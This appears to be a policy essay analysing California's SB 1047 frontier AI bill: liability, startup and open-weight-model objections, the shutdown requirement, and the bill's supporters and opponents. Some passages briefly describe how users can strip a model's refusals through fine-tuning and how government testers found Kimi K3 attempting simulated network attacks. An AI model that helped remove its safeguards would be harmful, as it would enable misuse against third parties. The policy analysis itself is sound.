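Anthropic mainly asked for deterrence in place of "pre-harm enforcement". Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause the damage.

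In its letter, Anthropic defended this by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Nobody would hold a manufacturer responsible for an attack that a terrorist had planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the misuse. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, Anthropic argued, so it has a duty to investigate how people might misuse the model and to take reasonable steps against such misuse.

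Legislators adopted much of the list. They tied reasonable care to the quality of the protocol, required its publication and deleted the rules on uniform pricing. They also accepted part of Anthropic's complaint about testing. The company had said it was impractical to specify every test before a training run that might last months, and the August text instead required developers to record the specific tests before release. It still required enough detail for others to repeat the tests, a requirement Anthropic had wanted to relax.

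Several of Anthropic's other requests failed. It wanted 15 days to report an incident because a 72-hour deadline might distract the people dealing with it, but the deadline stayed at 72 hours. The identity checks on cloud customers also stayed, although Anthropic thought they duplicated federal requirements. It asked for whistleblower protection to cover only direct employees, and only reports about false statements or breaches of the protocol, but the final version protected a far wider range of people and reports. It also failed to get "comparable severity" harms removed from the definition of critical harm, or to get authorized military and intelligence operations excluded.

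On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", but it still worried about the audits. The agency's safety guidance was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors had to judge whether a developer had met every requirement, including reasonable care. A badly run agency could therefore have used the audits to impose the kind of detailed rules the amendments had supposedly removed.

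### Better targeted, or stripped of prevention?

According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), some people believed the August changes weakened the bill but made it easier to pass. Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable" proposals and addressed the industry's core concerns. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, thought the amendments were mostly "about optics" and did little for universities or open-source developers.

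The amended bill was arguably better targeted because people knew so little about preventing AI catastrophes. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time the company applied it to a product. If they had that much trouble with their own policy, a new state agency could easily have required the wrong precautions and fined companies for choosing better ones. Under the amended bill, a developer could change its methods as it learned, and the state could collect penalties only when a failure had hurt someone or was about to.

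The opposite case is that deterrence works badly for the disasters SB 1047 was about. Suppose a $5 million round of tests would cut the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The tests would prevent $45 million in expected damage. But a developer that would go bankrupt after paying $4 billion would save only $3.6 million in expected liability, so it would skip the tests if it looked only at its legal risk. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that people who doubted the danger could decline to prepare for it "at their own peril", but most of the victims of a mass-casualty attack would be other people. The Senate committee's analysis had quoted a warning from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

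The second argument seems stronger as an objection to Anthropic's July proposal than to the bill that passed. That bill would still have required developers to write the protocol before training, assess the model before using it, submit to audits, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The state lost an easy way to punish a company that ignored those duties but happened to cause no harm. Under the April text, a developer that never wrote a protocol for a $200 million model could have owed at least $20 million. Under the final text, it would have owed no penalty unless its failure caused harm or an imminent threat.

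The state's main tool in such a case would have been an injunction, and the bill's supporters disagreed about how useful that was. Calvin said the bar would be high because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic thought the Attorney General still had broad authority to use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred, and that this could lead to overreach. If Calvin was right, a company with a missing or careless protocol might have gone uncorrected until the danger was already serious.

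## The claim that it would crush startups

Most of the bill's duties fell on companies that could spend $100 million on a single training run, but many of its opponents spoke for much smaller ones. On June 21, 2024, Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and coaches startups, released a letter opposing the bill, signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. Y Combinator's head of public policy called the letter the voice of "Little Tech", according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The signers argued that developers often cannot predict how people will use their models, and that liability for misuse would discourage investment. They warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

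The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, its partner Anjney Midha (2024) predicted that most startups would have to move to friendlier states or countries, and called the bill a "disastrous regressive tax on AI innovation". In an August letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued point by point that the bill applied to startups. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), NVCA, the national association of venture capital firms, objected to vague standards and criminal liability. Later that month, CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicized a consultancy's forecast that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave.

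These critics were not all describing the bill as it stood when they wrote.

| Date (2024) | Who | Claim | The text at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Midha | Developers must certify before training that a model has no hazardous capabilities | An optional exemption, which Wiener had agreed to drop the day before |
| June 21 | Y Combinator | Developers could go to jail over misuse | A perjury clause covered false certification only |
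| August 2 | a16z | Fine-tuning brings in startups whatever it costs | A compute threshold for fine-tuning, but no dollar floor |
| August | NVCA | Developers must certify that a model is free of hazards | Legislators had removed the safety determination in June |
| August 23 | CalChamber | Much of the industry will close or leave | The amended text of August 19 was already in print |

The argument that SB 1047 would crush startups combined five claims that need separate answers. Critics said that startups would train covered models themselves, that the bill's duties would reach companies building on other people's models, and that developers could go to prison. They also said that large developers would pass on their costs or restrict access to their models, and that legal uncertainty would scare off founders and investors the bill did not cover.

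### Would startups have trained covered models?

a16z wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. As evidence, it said that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted the cost of computing for one model, not everything a company had raised. A startup that raises $150 million and spends a third of it on ten training runs has spent an average of $5 million per run.

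Midha asked whether the $100 million would include data and researchers' salaries. The June 5 wording, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its markup, already excluded both by counting only computing power at market prices. Midha's question about the cost of earlier training runs was better, and the final text did not fully answer it.

Both critics expected the thresholds to reach smaller companies as technology improved. The objection was sound against the April text, which also covered cheaper models with similar performance. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that May, Wiener (2024) acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the wording could burden smaller developers and academics, and promised to look for changes. After June 5, however, a more efficient training method could remove a model from coverage but not add one. a16z compared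 the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s that would now apply to smartphones. Those controls limited operations per second, whereas the bill counted total operations and also required a training cost of $100 million for coverage. At the 15.8 trillion operations a second that a16z cited, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and, by estimate, GPT-4) and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, but developers had trained all three from scratch.

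A few startups would have been developers under the bill. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and less than two years later it released Grok-3, which was far above both thresholds. Wiener's repeated statement that the bill did not apply to startups was therefore slightly too strong, because the exemption depended on how much a company spent on a model, not its age.

### Companies that build on other people's models

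Most AI startups adapt a model that someone else has trained. a16z told Wiener that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", because the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum size for many kinds of change. The firm was right about the definition but wrong about its effect, because the duties belonged to a "developer", which from June onward meant whoever did the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. A startup that connected a covered model to a hospital's records system and sold the result would have made a derivative without becoming a developer.

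The bill's earlier definition of a developer gave startups more reason to worry. Until June, it covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. The same clause excluded application developers who used other people's models, and the bill exempted derivative models from most duties. Those exceptions would probably have protected a typical startup, but its founders might have needed a lawyer to be sure.

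a16z also identified a real gap in the July 3 text. The Frontier Model Division could lower the computing threshold for fine-tuning from 2027, and no dollar floor yet limited how far. Had the division chosen 10^24 operations, a startup could have become a developer by spending about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The division would have had to base its decision on scientific evidence and aim at the models that posed the greatest risk, so such a low figure was unlikely, but nothing in the bill ruled it out. The $10 million floor added in August did. A later coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, still complained that a state agency could revise the definitions. It could, but only for models that cost more than the fixed dollar amounts.

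The final text placed two lesser duties on companies that were not developers. The whistleblower rules applied to startups working as contractors for a covered developer. The rules for computing clusters applied only to operators with roughly 100,000 H100 chips, a number few cloud startups come close to owning. That figure assumes about 10^15 operations a second per chip, and it would be somewhat lower if one counted the faster, less precise arithmetic the chips can also do.

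### Could a developer have gone to prison?

Until August, the annual statement assessing a model's risks was a certificate that an officer had to sign under penalty of perjury. The only crime was lying in the certificate. The bill did not make it a crime to build a model that later caused harm, or to fail to foresee that harm.

On July 1, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called the jail claim "categorically false" because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. a16z replied that the exact legal standard was willfulness, meaning that the person willingly makes the statement and knows the relevant facts. The two descriptions are close in practice. An officer who knowingly certified a false test result to meet a deadline could commit perjury without wishing to hurt anyone, but an honest mistake would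 not be perjury.

Suppose a company's tests find no sign that its model can help make a biological weapon, and the officer reports that result. If a terrorist group later uses the model to make such a weapon, the officer has not committed perjury, however badly the tests were designed. The officer would commit perjury by certifying that the model had passed the tests after reading a report showing that it had failed.

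a16z was worried about a case between these two, in which an officer leaves out a remote danger and prosecutors later treat the omission as a lie. California's Penal Code gives this worry some support, because section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who flatly certified that a model could never help a terrorist would have been taking a risk. But the certificate asked for an assessment, so the officer could have said how uncertain it was.

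The firm made a better argument when it predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, making the certificate less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which, past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The same could have happened under the final bill, which still required an officer to sign an annual statement.

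The August amendments removed the perjury clause and left only civil penalties in the bill, though the ordinary laws against false filings still applied.

### What compliance would have cost

Opponents often mentioned compliance costs but rarely estimated them. CalChamber publicized a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors, and the Chamber's summary gives 2023 totals for one AI-related sector: 111,259 employees, $24 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These figures show how much California would have lost if the whole sector had left, but they don't estimate how likely that was or what a developer would have spent to comply.

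The closest estimate is for New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that also applied to models costing $100 million or more. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used leading language models to estimate from the bill's text how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, a critic of the bill, thought the wide range showed how unpredictable the burden would be.

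AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* quotes wage rates of $100.61 an hour for lawyers and $56.40 for a mix of lawyers, compliance officers and office staff. At the mixed rate, the first year's hours would cost between $60,000 and $158,000, or at most 0.16 percent of a $100 million training budget. Even if outside lawyers did all 2,810 hours of work at $1,000 an hour, it would cost $2.8 million, or 2.8 percent of that budget.

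These estimates are rough at best. Language models produced them, the New York bill was not identical to SB 1047, and staff hours do not include the computing used for tests, protection against foreign intelligence services, or revenue lost to a delayed release. Security alone could have cost much more than paperwork, although the largest companies had already promised to protect their model weights. Still, much depended on the definitions, because a cost of $158,000 is minor for a company training a $100 million model but would take 8 percent of the money of a startup that had raised $2 million.

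### Prices, access and legal fears

A startup with no duties under the bill could still have suffered if the bill affected the developers whose models it used. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said the bill would "limit startups' access to advanced models". a16z pointed out that a startup could suddenly lose the model its product relied on if the state obtained a shutdown order. Even under the August text, an injunction could have had the same effect. Developers might also have restricted who could use their models for biology or security work, which would have affected legitimate startups in those fields.

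Higher prices seem a smaller worry. If a developer earned $1 billion a year from its models and spent $10 million on compliance, it could recover the cost by raising prices 1 percent. It also could not have shifted its liability to customers by contract.

Another concern was that AI companies would leave California or withhold products there. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". a16z noted that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its rules. But Wiener argued that moving a headquarters would achieve nothing, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Representative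 Zoe Lofgren that opponents of the state's data privacy law had also predicted an exodus, and that it never came. a16z thought courts would not let California regulate work done elsewhere. If so, moving might have helped a covered developer, but a startup with no duties under the bill would have had no reason to leave because of it.

The fear of lawsuits is harder to assess. Y Combinator's letter said the bill's vague terms would be "fodder for judges". Wiener replied that people injured by an AI model could already sue its developer, however small the company. That was a good answer to anyone who thought startups had no liability before the bill. a16z objected that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims, but the rule it cited concerns purely financial losses and would not have protected a developer from lawsuits by strangers whom its model had helped to injure.

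Wiener also made the bill sound milder than it was, so founders who compared his July letter with the text had some reason to be suspicious. The letter said the state could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the bill at the time allowed penalties for any violation.

By August, a founder planning a $5 million training run could be fairly sure that SB 1047 would not apply to it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) told companies below the dollar thresholds that, with minor exceptions, the law did not apply to them. But investors and founders act on what they believe a law says, so prominent investors who warned that developers could go to jail may themselves have frightened some people away from AI.

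### Startups that hope to grow

The startup argument is more persuasive for a company that wants to become the next Anthropic. Such a company would have had no duties under the bill in its early years, but all of them would have applied once it built its first $100 million model. The Chamber of Progress (2024) warning about entrenched incumbents, which House Science Committee Democrats repeated in August, is strongest in this case.

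Fixed costs do favor large companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a newcomer whose only model cost $110 million pays 9 percent of its training budget, and a company that spends $2 billion on training pays half a percent. The newcomer could also go bankrupt if a court stopped it from offering its only model, while Google could keep selling advertising. Venture investors depend on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, so a rule that affects only the successes could still matter to them when they first invest.

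SB 1047 probably would not have mattered much to startups. If one startup in 500 ever trained a covered model, and compliance cost it $10 million, the expected cost per startup would be $20,000. A startup would pay the $10 million only after raising more than $100 million. The risk of an injunction or a very large damages award is harder to price. But ordinary negligence law already exposed such a company to ruinous damages, and the bill's protocols and audits might have reassured investors as well as burdened them.

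The texts settle most of the dispute about who would have had duties and who could have gone to prison. The claims about suppliers, founders and investors were predictions, and nobody could test them because the bill never took effect.

| Claim | Earlier versions | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Startups would train covered models | Possible before June 5, when cheaper models with similar performance counted | False, except for startups spending over $100 million on one model |
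| Duties would reach companies building on others' models | Unclear until June; until August, the state could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to a startup's level | False for fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, apart from whistleblower rules for contractors |
| Developers could go to prison for not foreseeing misuse | False; perjury covered only knowingly false certification | False; the bill had no criminal penalties |
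| Large developers would pass on costs or restrict access | Untested | Untested |
| Legal uncertainty would deter founders and investors | Untested | Untested |

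## The claim that it would end open models

The fear that developers would restrict access to their models was strongest for open-weight models, which startups, universities and hobbyists can run without going through the developer. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, called the bill an attack on open source. When Meta, which publishes the Llama models, made a similar criticism, Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The bill contained no general ban, but it did prohibit releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that publishes its weights would have found that rule much harder to satisfy than one that keeps them private.

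### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban a customer or repair a safeguard after launch. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them and has much less power to do any of this, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explained. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain the relevant knowledge, and users who have the weights can remove that safeguard with a little fine-tuning.

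Suppose a model could give useful help on 40 of 100 test questions about making a biological weapon, but it refuses to answer 39 of those 40. A company selling access to the model can reasonably plan around one useful answer, while watching for customers who get past the refusals. A company publishing the weights has to assume that someone will remove the refusals and get all 40 answers. SB 1047 would have required developers to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" when testing, and to test for later modifications. The bill could therefore have allowed a company to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights.

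### Responsibility for other people's copies

Until June 2024, the bill exempted derivative models from most of its duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto different machines and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments closed this loophole by making developers responsible for derivatives as well as covered models. A copy downloaded to someone else's server was also a derivative, so it mattered which duties applied to copies the developer no longer controlled.

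| Duty in the final bill | Did it extend to copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft and unsafe modification | No |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Test for risks from later modifications | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to build in safeguards | Yes |
| Make harmful actions traceable to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
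| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes |

The bill's duties that required continuing control did not apply to copies the developer had given away, but its pre-release duties covered whatever other people might later do with the model. A publisher of open weights would therefore have had to do most of its safety work before release.

Someone who fine-tuned another company's model became the responsible developer only after passing both of the bill's fine-tuning thresholds. Wiener presented the $10 million threshold as a response to the open-source community's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). It protected people who fine-tune models, but a higher threshold also left the original developer responsible for more of other people's work. At $2 per chip-hour, someone else could have spent almost $42 million on fine-tuning before taking over the developer's duties.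 In June, the Assembly committee had doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much additional training, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible."

The final text also contained what looks like a drafting mistake. The June version counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The Legislature later added a condition that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $15 million was a derivative, but a copy stripped of its safeguards for $5,000 was not. The bill's supporters had described nearly the reverse, with the original developer remaining responsible for cheap modifications.

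A court might have worked around the mistake. The protocol had to address "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards, regardless of cost. The Attorney General could also have argued that the developer materially enabled the harm by releasing the original model, whatever the legal status of the altered copy. But a developer facing a large penalty would certainly have pointed to the literal wording.

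### The kill switch

The best-known objection to the bill's treatment of open models came from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*. Li argued that the bill would devastate the open-source community because every model over the threshold would need a "kill switch", and people would hesitate to write code around a program that someone might delete.

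The shutdown rule had never clearly required this. In early June, it already excluded models that people had obtained under a license offered to everyone on the same terms, as open licenses usually are. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee replaced it. The new definition included only derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it did not put the same limit on the covered model itself. The final text limited both. The committee also explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware instead of the models people downloaded.

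Wiener had made the same point in July, before Li's essay appeared. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) told Li that legislators had written the exception specifically so that open developers could comply. Fortune disclosed beneath the article that Wiener's office had helped arrange it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read the rule the same way in *Dear Fei-Fei*. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley objected that open developers could not track changes to their code or ensure that an off switch worked. He was right about the technology, but the final bill did not require developers to switch off other people's copies.

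The separate shutdown duty for operators of large computing clusters could have affected users of open models, because it also applied to machines that were only running a model. A company that rented enough chips to train a covered model could have had them shut down even if it used them only to run an open one. A student or small startup would have rented far fewer chips.

### Would publishing have become too great a legal risk?

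Li's other main premise was that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although nobody can predict every use. Ng had raised a similar objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, criticizing an earlier version's definition of a "hazardous capability". That definition included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. This would have been a very demanding test for an open model. The June amendments removed the term and the fine-tuning clause but kept the duty to consider later modifications.

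Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open development, compared an open model to a word processor in an August 8 letter to Wiener. A word processor's maker cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. SB 1047 counted only harm that the developer had caused or materially enabled, so the comparison is an argument against a different kind of law, one that makes developers guarantee their users' good behavior. A model that supplies the missing steps in making a weapon adds a great deal to its user's abilities, while a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's.

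The three organizations had a better argument about testing. The bill then required developers to identify specific tests and results that would provide "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, including ones that did not yet exist. After the August change to reasonable care, developers no longer needed a conclusive test result. The final definitions also omitted the term "open-source artificial intelligence model", which the organizations had criticized for excluding models with some use restrictions.

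Meta complained that the bill required companies "to meet standards that don't exist", since nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it described. The bill let each company choose its own tests, which partly answers the complaint. But uncertainty about testing is a bigger problem for open developers. If a closed company discovers after release that its tests missed a danger, it can change the model for every customer. An open developer can publish a safer version, but people who downloaded the dangerous one can keep using it.

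Lawyers would have had two more reasons to be cautious about open releases. Open-source licenses commonly disclaim liability, but SB 1047 would have voided any term that waived liability for breaking its rules. A developer might also have had to pay for harm caused by someone whose download earned it nothing, whereas a company selling access at least receives money from the customers who create the risk.

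Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned whether such risks were close. The Nation (2024) quoted him asking whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". In September, he wrote that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*. If LeCun was right about the technology, the release ban should have stopped very few models, because a model that cannot help cause a catastrophe poses no unreasonable risk of one. Open developers would have faced paperwork and audits, but they could have kept publishing. The bill would then have ended open models only if courts or company lawyers had badly overestimated the danger. That could have happened, particularly in the first few years, before any judge had decided a case.

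Bengio, who disagreed with LeCun about the danger, acknowledged that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think openness was good in every case. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could recall the model. He thought a democratic process should decide when the risks of publishing a model outweighed the benefits. Bengio's position is more convincing than Wiener's statement that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open models, because a rule that never prevented a release would have offered little protection.

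### Llama 3.1 405B and a larger successor

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of mid-2024, was too small for SB 1047 to cover. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 38 percent of the bill's threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost about $53 million. Anyone could therefore have copied, altered and sold the model without creating a covered model derivative.

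A successor trained with three times as much computing would have passed both thresholds, using 1.14 × 10^26 operations at a cost of about $158 million. Before training it, Meta would have had to publish a safety protocol, protect the weights from theft and be able to stop the training run. The security requirement would have applied even if Meta planned to give the weights away, because the company would not yet have known whether they were safe to publish.

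Before release, Meta would have had to test the model both as built and as others might alter it. It could have hired specialists to remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on material about weapons or hacking, and repeat the tests. Spending $1 million on this would have bought about 500,000 chip-hours and added 0.6 percent to the cost of training. No budget could have covered every possible alteration. An outsider could have fine-tuned the successor with almost four-fifths as much computing as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta would still have been the responsible developer. Reasonable care presumably would not have required Meta to reproduce a stranger's $40 million fine-tuning project, but the bill did not specify how much testing Meta had to do.

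If the tests showed no unreasonable risk, Meta could have published the weights. If they did show one, it could have retrained the model, released a weaker version, or perhaps sold access with safeguards and monitoring. Publishing anyway would have exposed the company to damages and a penalty of up to $15.8 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat.

The annual compliance statement would have been a lasting nuisance for developers of open models, because it was due for as long as a model remained in public use. The developer of a closed model can retire it and stop filing, but Meta could not have retired copies on other people's machines. On one reading of the bill, Meta would have had to file a statement every year until everyone stopped using those copies.

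### Universities and their models

Li argued that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying open-weight models and universities can't afford to build their own. In the letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, academics also warned that the bill would stifle open-source development. The letter's 228 signatories included professors at UC Berkeley.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replied that academics had no compliance duties because they did not train models large enough to be covered. Li had acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but she wanted governments to spend much more on university research. A well-funded project could then have crossed the threshold, and a private university such as Stanford would have been a developer like any company. That seems reasonable if its model were as dangerous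 as a company's.

Her argument about access is harder to dismiss. Universities would have kept every open model already released, and the bill would not have covered new ones below its thresholds. But they might have lost access to the most capable new models, which safety researchers most need to examine. Access through a company's servers is a poor substitute, because researchers usually cannot inspect or change the weights. A developer might have shared a risky model's weights with selected laboratories for evaluation, since the ban on making models available applied to commercial and public use, but small universities would probably not have been among the first chosen.

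### Who leads in late 2026

Some opponents expected other countries to benefit. China was the most likely beneficiary, because developers around the world could build on Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing their best ones. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that the bill would undermine American leadership in AI, and the House Science Committee Democrats feared a "pernicious impact" on competitiveness. The Democrats' letter cited federal advice to monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them yet.

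China has taken the lead in open models even though SB 1047 never became law. As of early December 2026, the best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. By that measure, on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, while its earlier comparison found three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came unusually close at its launch in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

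The vetoed bill cannot have caused this lead, so Chinese success is not evidence that the opponents' prediction was right. But that success does make their argument more relevant to any future law. California could have sued Moonshot for breaking SB 1047 if the company did business in the state, but it would have had trouble collecting a penalty in Beijing and could not have removed the weights from the internet. Enforcing the law against Meta and Amazon would have been much easier. Holding back an American model might also have prevented little harm when a stronger Chinese one was available to everyone.

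American companies now use the competition argument to promote open models. Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), noted that open-source software supports most of the internet and that the US military uses it.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

Moonshot's precautions are evidence of what an open developer can do. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed cyberattack material from its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping the model's general programming skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

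Moonshot compared the result with a similar model trained without these cuts, using its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
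| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which it replaced.

Removing knowledge works better for open-weight models than adding refusals, because a user cannot recover the missing knowledge just by persuading the model to cooperate. NIST reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. A later open model with K3.1 Pro's skills could be considerably more dangerous, whatever its developer had taught it to refuse.

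The example shows that an open developer can do something about misuse. It also weakens the claim that only American developers would face restrictions, since China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware a week before the release. But Moonshot made its cuts without facing a lawsuit in California. A hacker could try to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning the model on hacking material. SB 1047 would have required the company to take reasonable care to test for that before publishing the model.

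A judge might have accepted the cuts as reasonable care, especially since a rival's open model scored higher. Or the judge might have asked why Moonshot published a model that could still exploit four out of five flaws in its own test. An American company planning a similar release would have had to guess how a judge would rule, and a cautious one might have decided not to release the weights.

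## Who supported and opposed the bill, and why

When SB 1047 reached Newsom in September 2024, its supporters included Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, while Meta, Mozilla and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Newsom said the bill had "divided so many folks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

### The supporters

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, made the scientific case for the bill with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (August 7, 2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum". They pointed out that it required no license or government permission before training or release, and that it did not make companies liable for catastrophes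 regardless of fault. They thought some catastrophic risks could appear within years. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is weak, because a company that sees almost no danger can still object to paying for audits and lawyers.

Employees of AI companies also signed a letter supporting the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers wrote separately to criticize their old employer's opposition, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). A different letter, "A Right to Warn", in which current and former AI company staff asked the companies to commit to openness about risks, came out in June 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at the top of its analysis.

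More than 100 organizations and companies, including SAG-AFTRA and the software company Notion, endorsed the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). In September more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures asked Newsom to stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". ParentsTogether Action (2024) wrote on September 17 that parents were always catching up with new threats to their children, such as social media. These groups would have had no duties under the bill. Their letters are good evidence of how widely people distrusted large technology companies, but they are little help in judging whether the bill's provisions would have worked.

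The bill would have imposed duties on Musk's company xAI. On August 26 he called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, because governments regulate any other product that could endanger the public. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* also quoted Wiener, who said that he and Musk were not fans of each other but agreed on this. Musk's position was less surprising than his politics suggested, because he had advocated AI regulation for years. He was also competing with OpenAI, which the bill would have covered too.

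### The opponents

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill. Google and Meta had also sent him letters raising concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill from spring onward, and trade associations sent many veto requests in August. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, warned that the bill would damage innovation, the state's economy and national security. Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council and TechFreedom, signed a joint letter urging a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

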